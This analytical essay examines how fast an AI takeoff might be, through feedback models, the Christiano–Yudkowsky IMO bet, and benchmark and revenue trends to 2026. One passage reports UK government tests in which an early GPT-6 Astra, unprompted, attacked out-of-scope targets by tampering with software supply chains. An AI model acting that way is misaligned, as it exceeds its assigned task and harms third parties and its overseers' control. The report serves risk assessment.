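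How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if two inputs are good substitutes and below 1 if each is of limited use without the other. Suppose researchers and computing power are equally important at the start, and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. Research output then rises about 266-fold if the elasticity is 2, but only doubles if it is 0.5.

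Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and computing power were substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of the most advanced systems, the two were complements, meaning that a shortage of either limited the usefulness of the other. The same data therefore support a possible intelligence explosion under the first model and a bottleneck that would prevent one under the second.

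The disagreement is about whether researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale. Chan and colleagues think that small experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger systems, but they also note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same computers over time. This helps only if the experiments don't have to grow as fast as the algorithms improve.

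Some discoveries may also be useful only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which ability equals computing power multiplied by algorithm quality, but quality above the level of computing power has no effect. With 10 units of computing power, ability cannot exceed 100. A sudden improvement in algorithms beyond that limit would raise ability only as factories produced new chips, which happens on a human timescale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large systems more, though less extremely than in this example.

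Chan and colleagues say the longest training runs can last three months or more, which would be a serious obstacle if software were otherwise doubling every few days. Developers might get around it by repeatedly improving the same system after training, or by finding ways to train new ones faster, but nobody knows how much these methods can help.

### How strong the feedback is now

All these estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the work. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop as it is today. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research improves the algorithms. They multiply the strengths of these three links, and if the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

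They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that 1% more research effort improves algorithms by about 1% in the long run, and that 1% better algorithms add about 0.065 points to the index. From this they calculate that each additional point must make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise productivity by at least that much.

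The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI was speeding up engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and another survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2% to 4% a point.

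But the recent gain per point may differ from the average. If all of the fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have brought a 19% gain, and the loop would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is also uncertain. It rests on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, but a more recent estimate is ten times. Using the higher number and changing nothing else would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the measured 9%. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in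 six months.

Two of the paper's authors discussed an early version in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests what advanced AI systems can do. They called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems the right amount of confidence. People can check each part of the calculation, which makes it better than a guess about p, but modest changes to its inputs reverse the answer.

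Early gains could also make the feedback loop look stronger than it is. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach two metres might clear the lower branches in a morning and then have nothing left within reach. A forecast based only on that morning would greatly overestimate the afternoon's harvest. A taller robot could resume picking, so the long-run pace depends on how quickly the robots get taller and how many apples are higher up.

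The loop might also produce only abilities that help with AI research. Improvements to an algorithm are relatively easy to check, while many other jobs offer slower and less certain feedback. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration in such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than one that transforms the whole economy. But their calculation leaves out a second loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and so for still better AI. They expect this loop to be slower, but it would strengthen the overall feedback.

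Rapid progress does not by itself show that the loop has crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev 2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number like the one used for diseases. The number is the ratio of how much an improvement raises later research productivity to how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 3%, but mistakes and delays in development waste half of that, and further progress becomes 1% harder. The reproduction number is then 1.5, and the improvement leads to larger ones. Hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress, but in Burtsev's basic model it doesn't change this number.

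The delay before an improvement reaches the next generation of systems limits how fast the loop can run. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the delay is six months, an additional gain takes at least ten months to double, even with unlimited research capacity. If the number is 1.1, doubling takes more than three and a half years. A loop that has just crossed the threshold would therefore look much like ordinary progress at first.

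Burtsev also shows that measuring feedback within one company may not be enough, because companies learn from one another. Suppose there are two similar companies, and each improvement leads to further improvements totalling 0.7 of its size at the company that made it and 0.4 at its competitor. The reproduction number is 0.7 within each company but 1.1 for the two together. A company could therefore measure its own feedback correctly and find that it was fading, even though feedback across the industry was growing.

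## How the two expectations have fared against AI progress

Estimates of feedback concern the future, but the record since 2021 already allows a more modest test of whether AI has so far improved as Yudkowsky or Christiano expected. In their discussion, both claimed support from the recent past. Yudkowsky thought that progress from 2015 to 2020 had gone further in his direction than he had expected. Christiano thought that any predictions drawn from Yudkowsky's views for those years would have been much more wrong than right. He wanted forecasts on record because otherwise either of them could claim afterwards to have been right.

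### What each man risked in 2021

Christiano expected coding assistants to speed up programming greatly before AI became powerful enough to end the world. He suggested that annual revenue from tools like Codex would quickly reach a level below $10 million and then double every year. He also expected investment in AI to grow into the trillions of dollars, and he thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe.

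Yudkowsky replied that he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought he might bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's forecast. Christiano doubted that such a bet would work, because only a big jump in value would surprise him, and he would be no more surprised than Yudkowsky if the tools failed to make money.

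Christiano and Yudkowsky then considered a bet in which stagnation would count for neither side, smooth exponential growth in companies' income would count for Christiano, and a jumpier path would count for Yudkowsky. Christiano pointed out that programmers might be slow to adopt a suddenly better tool, which would make a jump in ability look smooth. Yudkowsky worried that competition could keep companies' income far below what their tools were worth to users, and they stopped for the night without agreeing on a bet.

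Yudkowsky did make a prediction about investment. Christiano expected trillions of dollars to go into AI and probably trillions to come back as revenue, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Yudkowsky also thought 10% world economic growth would be hard to reach. He didn't rule it out, but he would have taken it as a sign that Christiano's forecast was coming true. He was most confident about what happens after AI has become very powerful, and he said much less about the years before.

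### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a disagreement they could put numbers on. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems, and about 8% of contestants win gold medals. Christiano explains in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests.

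Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. The contest's coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI announced the same score, and Willison, in a post with the same title, notes that both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and missed problem 6. Some people had been unsure whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year, which a commenter on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* tried to clear up, but the July result met both deadlines. According to a reply under Christiano's post, he confirmed the outcome.

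Yudkowsky had given an AI gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's forecasting over Christiano's. Someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84) in Christiano's favor, giving him 52% of the weight.

Christiano originally suggested that observers update by a factor of 2, but he moved the passage to a footnote after a commenter objected that neither he nor Yudkowsky had spent much time on the question and that a factor of about 1.05 would be more reasonable. The commenter seems right. Another commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability even higher than 16%, so Yudkowsky's forecast did not depend on anything distinctive in his view of takeoff.

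Christiano also wrote down beforehand how a gold medal might change his own mind. He thought it might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than a slow march of smooth scaling does. A consistent forecaster who expects to move up after one result must expect to move down after the other. If x is the probability of a hard takeoff without a gold medal, then:

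0.30 = 0.08 × 0.50 + 0.92 × x

This gives about 28%. A medal would therefore have moved him by 20 percentage points, and its absence by less than two.

But in the same post, he explained why the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, it had little economic importance, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. These reasons seem more persuasive than the move from 30% to 50%, which is hard to reconcile with them. The bet was about a date, so Yudkowsky could have won it through either a steep but steady climb or a jump.

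Progress from 2024 to 2025 was rapid. In 2024, DeepMind's specialised systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 system was a language model that read the original problems and finished within four and a half hours.

The gold medal followed earlier progress, though. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) noted that the best general-purpose language models could already solve two of six problems on a similar American contest. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. On that account, Christiano was wrong about how soon AI would reach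 gold, but the medal is poor evidence of a jump.

### Capabilities since 2023

Two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, cover a wide range of abilities. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that a system completes half the time.

| System | Date | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
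| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024. The best score on the index has since risen by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. The new pace has held, with the score rising by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

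By September 2026, this faster growth had put the index about 17 points above where the old pace would have taken it. That gap equals roughly two years of progress at the old pace, but it built up over many releases, which makes it a steeper trend rather than a jump.

Christiano expects progress to accelerate, so the upward bend in the index fits his view better than a straight line would. But hyperbolic growth should keep getting faster, and the index has climbed at a nearly constant rate since the bend. A steady index doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's view either. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates that view with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely the year it goes from 66 to 200.

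METR's time horizons also show a steeper trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Other groups' later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose about 3.4-fold in six months, which fits the faster trend without any obvious jump.

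After that, the measure becomes nearly useless for this dispute. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so "at least 16 hours" is only a lower bound. METR could not reliably distinguish a later system that can handle thirty-hour tasks from one that can handle three-thousand-hour tasks. The lack of a visible jump since March 2026 is therefore not evidence that no jump has occurred.

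### Two possible jumps

The ARC-AGI-3 results look most like a jump. The test is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, software that connects any company's model to the puzzles in the same way.

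The rise looks more regular if one treats each score as a chance of success and converts it into odds. A score of 0.50% means odds of 1 to 199, while 62.7% means odds of about 1.7 to 1. The odds rose about 86-fold between March and July and nearly fourfold in the next six weeks. In both periods, they roughly tripled every month.

This doesn't prove that progress was smooth. Three points fit many curves, and after seeing the results, someone could always look for a scale on which they appear smooth, as Yudkowsky feared with Go. The results also don't show whether the improvement between March and July came from many small steps or one large one. A forecaster in March had almost nothing to extrapolate from.

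The measure also makes the change look more dramatic. People who design new tests usually choose problems that current systems can't solve, which is partly why scores start near zero. Scores depend on the harness too. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working context. Converted to odds, the score rose about 600-fold with the change of harness, compared with about 335-fold over six months of new models. The safest conclusion is that ability on these puzzles rose extremely fast, but we can't tell from the scores whether it jumped.

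Computer security is the other candidate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported results above the earlier trend. A few results above the trend could be the start of a steeper one, the effect of one unusual advance, or chance. Later results on the same tasks would help show which.

A newer result from the institute is harder to interpret. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in simulated tests, an early version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This more than fourfold rise reflects both what the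 systems could do and what they were inclined to do, so it doesn't measure either one separately.

AI Impacts' scale, on which even a moderate discontinuity equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate, would not help much in judging these cases. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, or about a billionfold increase. A system that suddenly handled tasks a hundred times as long would be only a little over two years ahead of the trend. The scale suits ships and explosives, but in a field moving this fast it would miss almost any jump that people might care about.

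### Revenue and capital spending

If a Codex-like tool had earned $10 million in 2022 and doubled its income every year, it would earn $160 million in 2026. Coding tools almost certainly earn much more than that. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue, which scales up recent revenue to a full year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Coding is one of Anthropic's main businesses, and even 1% of that revenue would be $650 million.

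Christiano's numbers, which he offered loosely, were far too low, but he did better on the shape of the curve. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). In September 2026, Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Each figure is a little over three times the one before, though the last interval was shorter.

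OpenAI's revenue may have jumped within that interval, because another report had put it at just over $40 billion seven weeks earlier. If both reports are right and count the same things, revenue rose by up to 75% in those seven weeks. But the sources may have defined revenue differently, which could easily explain the apparent jump.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, whereas it had planned capacity for tenfold growth (Clubic, *'It surprised us'*, 2026). Revenue would triple in a quarter at the higher rate, but grow about 1.8-fold at the planned one. A forecaster who had extrapolated the company's plan would therefore have been badly wrong within three months.

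In 2021, Christiano argued that if AI could end the world out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere. No product has done so. OpenAI and Anthropic now seem to earn more than that between them, but their revenue passed through smaller amounts first. Yudkowsky thought regulation would hold back most products, so he would not have expected many sudden successes. But he named coding tools as a lightly regulated business where, if he bet at all, he would bet on a big jump in income. The revenue figures therefore modestly favour Christiano's view of the shape of growth, but not his view of its speed.

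Capital spending has also risen steeply. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

Christiano's condition for moving towards Yudkowsky's view was a leap in research and development spending, from $100 billion ever to $1 trillion in a single year. Capital spending pays for buildings and chips, and companies use many of those chips to serve customers instead of doing research. Even if all of it counted as research and development, a 77% rise is far smaller than the leap he described. At that pace, spending would take about four years to grow tenfold.

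These sums are also getting closer to the trillions that Yudkowsky's model ruled out. Revenue is still far below the trillions in Christiano's picture, so his prediction hasn't come true yet, but it looks much more plausible than in 2021, when he estimated yearly spending on AI research at around $10 billion.

Christiano was less successful in predicting that competition would shrink Nvidia's lead in AI chips. He expected the company to lose its large markup over the coming years and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. In *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026), Fortune reports that Nvidia's revenue had more than doubled in a year. Revenue doesn't measure markup, but sales growing this fast indicate that rivals have not caught up. The forecast matters because Christiano's case for gradual progress assumes that competition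 seldom lets anyone keep a large advantage for long.

### What the quiet quarters can show

No hard takeoff has happened so far, which is some evidence against one. Suppose that in autumn 2024 somebody gave even odds to two hypotheses. On one, AI will make a sudden jump to far superhuman ability, equally likely in any of the next 20 quarters. On the other, there will be no such jump. By autumn 2026, eight quarters have passed quietly. If the jump hypothesis is true, the chance of this was 12 in 20, or 0.6, and otherwise it was 1. The probability of the jump hypothesis is now:

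0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

Two years of AI progress without a takeoff have therefore lowered a probability of 50% only to 37.5%, and one of 30% to about 20%.

| Quiet quarters so far | Probability that a jump is still coming | Probability of a jump next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 16 | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| 19 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Each quarter that passes without a jump makes one less likely overall but more likely in the next quarter, because if one is coming, it has fewer quarters left in which to happen. Someone could therefore become steadily more doubtful about a hard takeoff and still have good reason to prepare for it more urgently.

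How strongly quarters without a jump count as evidence against one depends heavily on when the jump could have happened. If it were equally likely in any of 48 quarters, eight quarters without it would lower its probability only from 50% to about 45%. If it could happen only after AI had taken over nearly all AI research, the quarters before then would be no evidence against it. Yudkowsky's view is close to the second case, since he expects the world economy to look ordinary until the end.

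Counting every smooth graph as separate evidence would also be a mistake, because the trends may be connected. Better systems earn more money, the money pays for more computers, and those computers help to produce better systems. Suppose a steady trend is 1.5 times as likely if no jump is coming as if one is. Six independent trends would then multiply the odds against a jump by about 11, but if all six mostly reflect one process, the factor may be little more than 1.5.

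Nothing like the growth in Christiano's doubling test has started, and its absence could eventually count against him as well. This isn't a problem for his view while AI still depends on people for most of its work, but it would become one if AI took over nearly all research and the economy kept growing at its usual rate.

### Scoring a theory that made no forecast

Christiano thinks believers in a fast takeoff have not accepted that AI's commercial success is evidence against their view. On the slow view, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, whereas on the fast view they should earn less, though how much less is unclear. He represented the fast view as assigning equal probability to each power of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion.

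That range spans six powers of ten. When AI revenue reaches $1 billion, it has passed two of them, which rules out a third of the fast view's possibilities and moves the odds by a factor of 1.5 towards a slow takeoff. At $100 billion, it has passed four, and the total factor is 3. If the press reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that level in 2026. By this scoring, somebody who started with even odds should now give a fast takeoff 25%.

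A believer in fast takeoff objected that he had never made such a prediction. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. He said it would be silly to claim that the law gives equal chances to every power of ten from a tiny fraction of a second to the age of the universe, and then to count the measured half-life against it. Someone who believes in the law can still estimate the half-life, but would use other knowledge to do it. Similarly, he would forecast AI revenue from what the systems can do and how large their markets are.

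Christiano replied that the fast-takeoff view does imply at least something about revenue. A takeoff is slow if weaker AI transforms the world before the decisive kind arrives, so anyone who expects a fast one must think that weaker AI won't do this. They might put the limit on its revenue between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case no evidence would count against them until AI earned that much. But he asked what principle would let weaker AI earn $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

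The critic also thought the early part of the range should not count, because everybody could have foreseen it. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using free translation websites in the 1990s. If the range starts at $10 billion, revenue of $100 billion has passed only one of three powers of ten, and the factor is 1.5 instead of 3. If it starts at $1 trillion, there is no penalty yet. The size of the penalty depends on limits that Christiano chose for his opponents.

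Believers in a fast takeoff should be judged by what they would have forecast if asked. If they would have given the same probabilities as Christiano for revenue in 2026, the outcome favours neither side. If they would have expected much less revenue, they should lose credit even though they never published a number. Their forecasts are difficult to reconstruct once everyone knows the outcome. In Yudkowsky's case there is at least some evidence, because he was vague about Codex but ruled out trillions of dollars of investment.

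A vague forecast can turn out better than a precise one. Suppose Alice gives a 70% chance that coding tools will earn between $50 million and $500 million in 2026, and only 2% that they will earn more than $5 billion. Bob spreads his probability evenly over the powers of ten from $1 million to $1 trillion, which gives those ranges 17% and 38%. Judged by the probability each gave to the range that occurred, Alice's forecast is about four times as good as Bob's if the tools earn $200 million, but Bob's is nineteen times as good as hers if they earn $10 billion.

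Christiano accepts that his way of scoring is lopsided, since nothing that happens before a fast takeoff could support the prediction of one. He compares it to a disagreement in which one person thinks the world will end on a particular date and another thinks it could end at any time before then. Every day the world survives counts against the second person. He regards this imbalance as unavoidable, but it applies only to people who make no other predictions. People who expect a fast takeoff could also publish forecasts of test scores and revenue for the years before it, and would gain credit whenever those forecasts were more accurate than his.

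## Setting probabilities when the mechanism is partly known

Forecasters know more about what drives AI progress than the bather knows about the shower valve, but much less than physicists knew about the first nuclear pile. They have a few years of steep trends and some rough measurements of feedback, and they disagree about how to combine them. They also use the word "default" in different ways, to mean a belief, a rule about who has the burden of proof, or an assumption to plan around.

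A bridge engineer might believe traffic will be light on most days, but design the bridge to hold a solid queue of lorries. If a haulage company wants a higher weight limit, she may expect the company to prove that this is safe. New evidence about traffic should change her belief, but not necessarily her design, which also depends on how bad a collapse would be. Similarly, someone could think a slow takeoff more likely, write an emergency plan for a six-month takeoff, and ask anyone who opposes the plan to show that it wastes money.

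People can plan around an assumption without believing it. In one scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, companies take years, not months, to fit AI into complex business processes. The Centre began with a list of 25 factors that could shape the path of AI, and a scenario writer has to make some assumption about such factors to write a story. Assuming slow adoption in a scenario is a mistake only if a reader takes it for a forecast.

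A burden of proof is easy to confuse with a belief about how likely something is. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who fear that AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case, according to a podcast description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023). That may be a sensible rule for a debate, but it doesn't make the danger less likely.

### Averaging three models

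A forecaster who can't tell which account of AI progress is right can give each one a weight and average their predictions. Suppose there are three accounts:

- Trend continuation: AI keeps improving roughly as it has since 2024. The chance that takeoff lasts under one year is 0.05.
- Feedback: AI takes over AI research and speeds up its own improvement. The chance is 0.4.
- Undiscovered insight: somebody finds a far better method, as Byrnes expects. The chance is 0.9.

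With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is:

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.24

The inputs are only illustrative. With them, feedback contributes 12 of the forecast's 24 percentage points, undiscovered insight contributes nine despite its small weight, and trend continuation contributes only three.

Moving 0.1 of weight from trend continuation to feedback raises the total to 27.5%, and moving it the other way lowers the total to 20.5%. Two people who disagree about where that 0.1 belongs would therefore differ by at most seven points. Moving the same 0.1 from trend continuation to undiscovered insight raises the total to 32.5%.

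How much an input matters also depends on how unsure people are about it. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, over ranges that someone might find plausible.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under trend continuation | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 22% to 27% |
| Chance under feedback | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 15% to 33% |
| Chance under undiscovered insight | 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.95 | 21% to 25% |
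| Weight of feedback, traded against trend continuation | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 17% to 31% |
| Weight of undiscovered insight, taken from the others in proportion | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.3 | 18% to 39% |

Given these ranges, the weight of undiscovered insight matters most, followed by the chance under feedback. The chance under feedback should go up if researchers find that small experiments reliably predict what works in very large systems, because a shortage of computing power would then be less of an obstacle. The weight of undiscovered insight is harder to estimate, because a method nobody has found produces no data. It should rise if a small team matches the leading systems with a thousandth of their computing power, and fall if existing methods keep overcoming their supposed limits.

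Evidence can also lower one weight and raise another. Suppose a company hands nearly all its research to AI and, a year later, progress is only slightly faster. Suppose also that this result has a probability of 0.5 under trend continuation, 0.1 under feedback, and 0.5 under undiscovered insight, because the last concerns a different kind of AI. By Bayes' theorem, the weights become 0.79, 0.08 and 0.13. Feedback loses almost three quarters of its weight, but the total falls only from 24% to 19%, and most of that 19% comes from undiscovered insight.

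The three accounts may also all be wrong. If the forecaster reserves a weight of 0.1 for something nobody has thought of and shrinks the other weights in proportion, the total could be from 21.6% to 31.6%, depending on the chance of a fast takeoff under an account that the forecaster can't describe.

### Giving a range

Some people would report the whole range instead of choosing a single number from it. Such a range is called an imprecise probability, and it includes every probability they think the evidence allows.

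A range of probabilities is often enough for a decision. If a safety measure is justified whenever the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year exceeds 10%, someone whose range is 15% to 40% should adopt it and doesn't need to narrow the range first. If the measure is justified only above 25%, that person needs a further rule to decide, such as acting on the highest probability in the range.

The main objection is that a wide range may never narrow. To learn from evidence, a person has to update every number in the range. Suppose the range for a fast takeoff is 5% to 60%, and the person sees something ten times as likely before a fast takeoff as before a slow one. The lower end rises to 34% and the upper end to 94%, so the range becomes slightly wider. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring it to between 84% and 99%. But a range of 0% to 100% stays the same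 however much evidence arrives. Leaving out the two end points doesn't help, because the range will still contain numbers too close to 0% or 100% for the evidence to move them far.

One remedy is to limit how stubborn the opinions in the set can be. Take the earlier problem of estimating how often a yearly record jumps. One can treat each opinion as if the person had already seen s imaginary years, with any share of them containing jumps. After n real years without a jump, the chance of one next year lies between:

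0 and s/(n + s)

If s is 2, the upper limit is 100% before any data, 29% after five quiet years and 3.8% after fifty. If s is 20, the upper limit is still 29% after fifty quiet years. The range narrows with more data, but someone has to choose s, and ignorance doesn't determine that number either. Takeoff is even harder because it will happen at most once, so it has no yearly record of its own.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude. If someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 30%, the average is about 10%, although two of the three possibilities are 1% or less. That average is still the right probability to use for a single bet, but it doesn't mean the risk is probably near 10%.

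### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

Uncertainty can also make people complacent. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is arguing that because we have no idea how a situation could go, it will be fine. They were discussing the risk that AI will wipe out humanity, but someone could use the same reasoning to expect a gradual takeoff because they don't know how AI will develop.

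Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels foresaw what they would lead to, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He also thinks that people talk themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a society holds together.

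Alexander tries to find a good argument in what Cowen says and considers three things it might mean. The first is that inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity. Alexander replies that one could equally count the times a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, as *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*, and get a base rate near 100% instead of near zero. The second is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander imagines a starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everybody, but that wouldn't make the chance of that 1%. The third is that anything unproven has no chance of happening, which Alexander compares to doctors dismissing human-to-human spread of the new coronavirus because nobody had yet studied it.

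These replies seem right. In particular, a class of outcomes can be likely even if each member is unlikely. If there were fifty separate routes to a hard takeoff, each with a 0.5% chance, the chance of a hard takeoff would be 25%. But Alexander's own rule, that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, has the same weakness as the principle of indifference, because the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

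His label also misses part of Cowen's argument. Cowen expects a great deal of disruption and doesn't promise that everything will be fine. He supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it. His main claim is that the stable period most Americans have lived through is ending anyway, so "ongoing stasis" isn't an option, and the question is whether people get something in return for the upheaval. If every option is equally uncertain, uncertainty alone is no reason to choose the cautious one.

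That is a reasonable argument, but Cowen supports it with forecasts. He thinks the good will considerably outweigh the bad, that international cooperation on AI isn't a real possibility, and that waiting might mean a more Chinese version of the technology. Someone who believes nobody can foresee such things should be agnostic about these claims too.

### Doubts about the numbers, and AI as a normal technology

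The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't use such probabilities. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. Insurers have records of similar drivers, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones nobody has observed. For extinction by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a suitable set of past cases nor a theory, so they regard the estimates as guesses.

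The guesses vary. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 0.38%.

A track record also can't show who is right about very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good except that he never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show which is better with a common scoring rule. If they answer the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand should be enough, because luck then affects both alike, but nobody makes that many forecasts either.

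This is a strong objection to comparing a risk of 1% with one of 0.01%. It is weaker against a forecast of 24% for a fast takeoff, because 24% is not a very small chance. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of milestones, such as test results and economic effects, and much of the evidence about takeoff is of this kind. Their objection still applies to the weights in the mixture, which we cannot check against a record of past takeoffs.

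Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the use of probabilities in policy even for rare or unique events. She has a stake in the matter as a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, but it is hard to dispute her point that numbers, unlike phrases such as "distant possibility", let other people track who is usually right.

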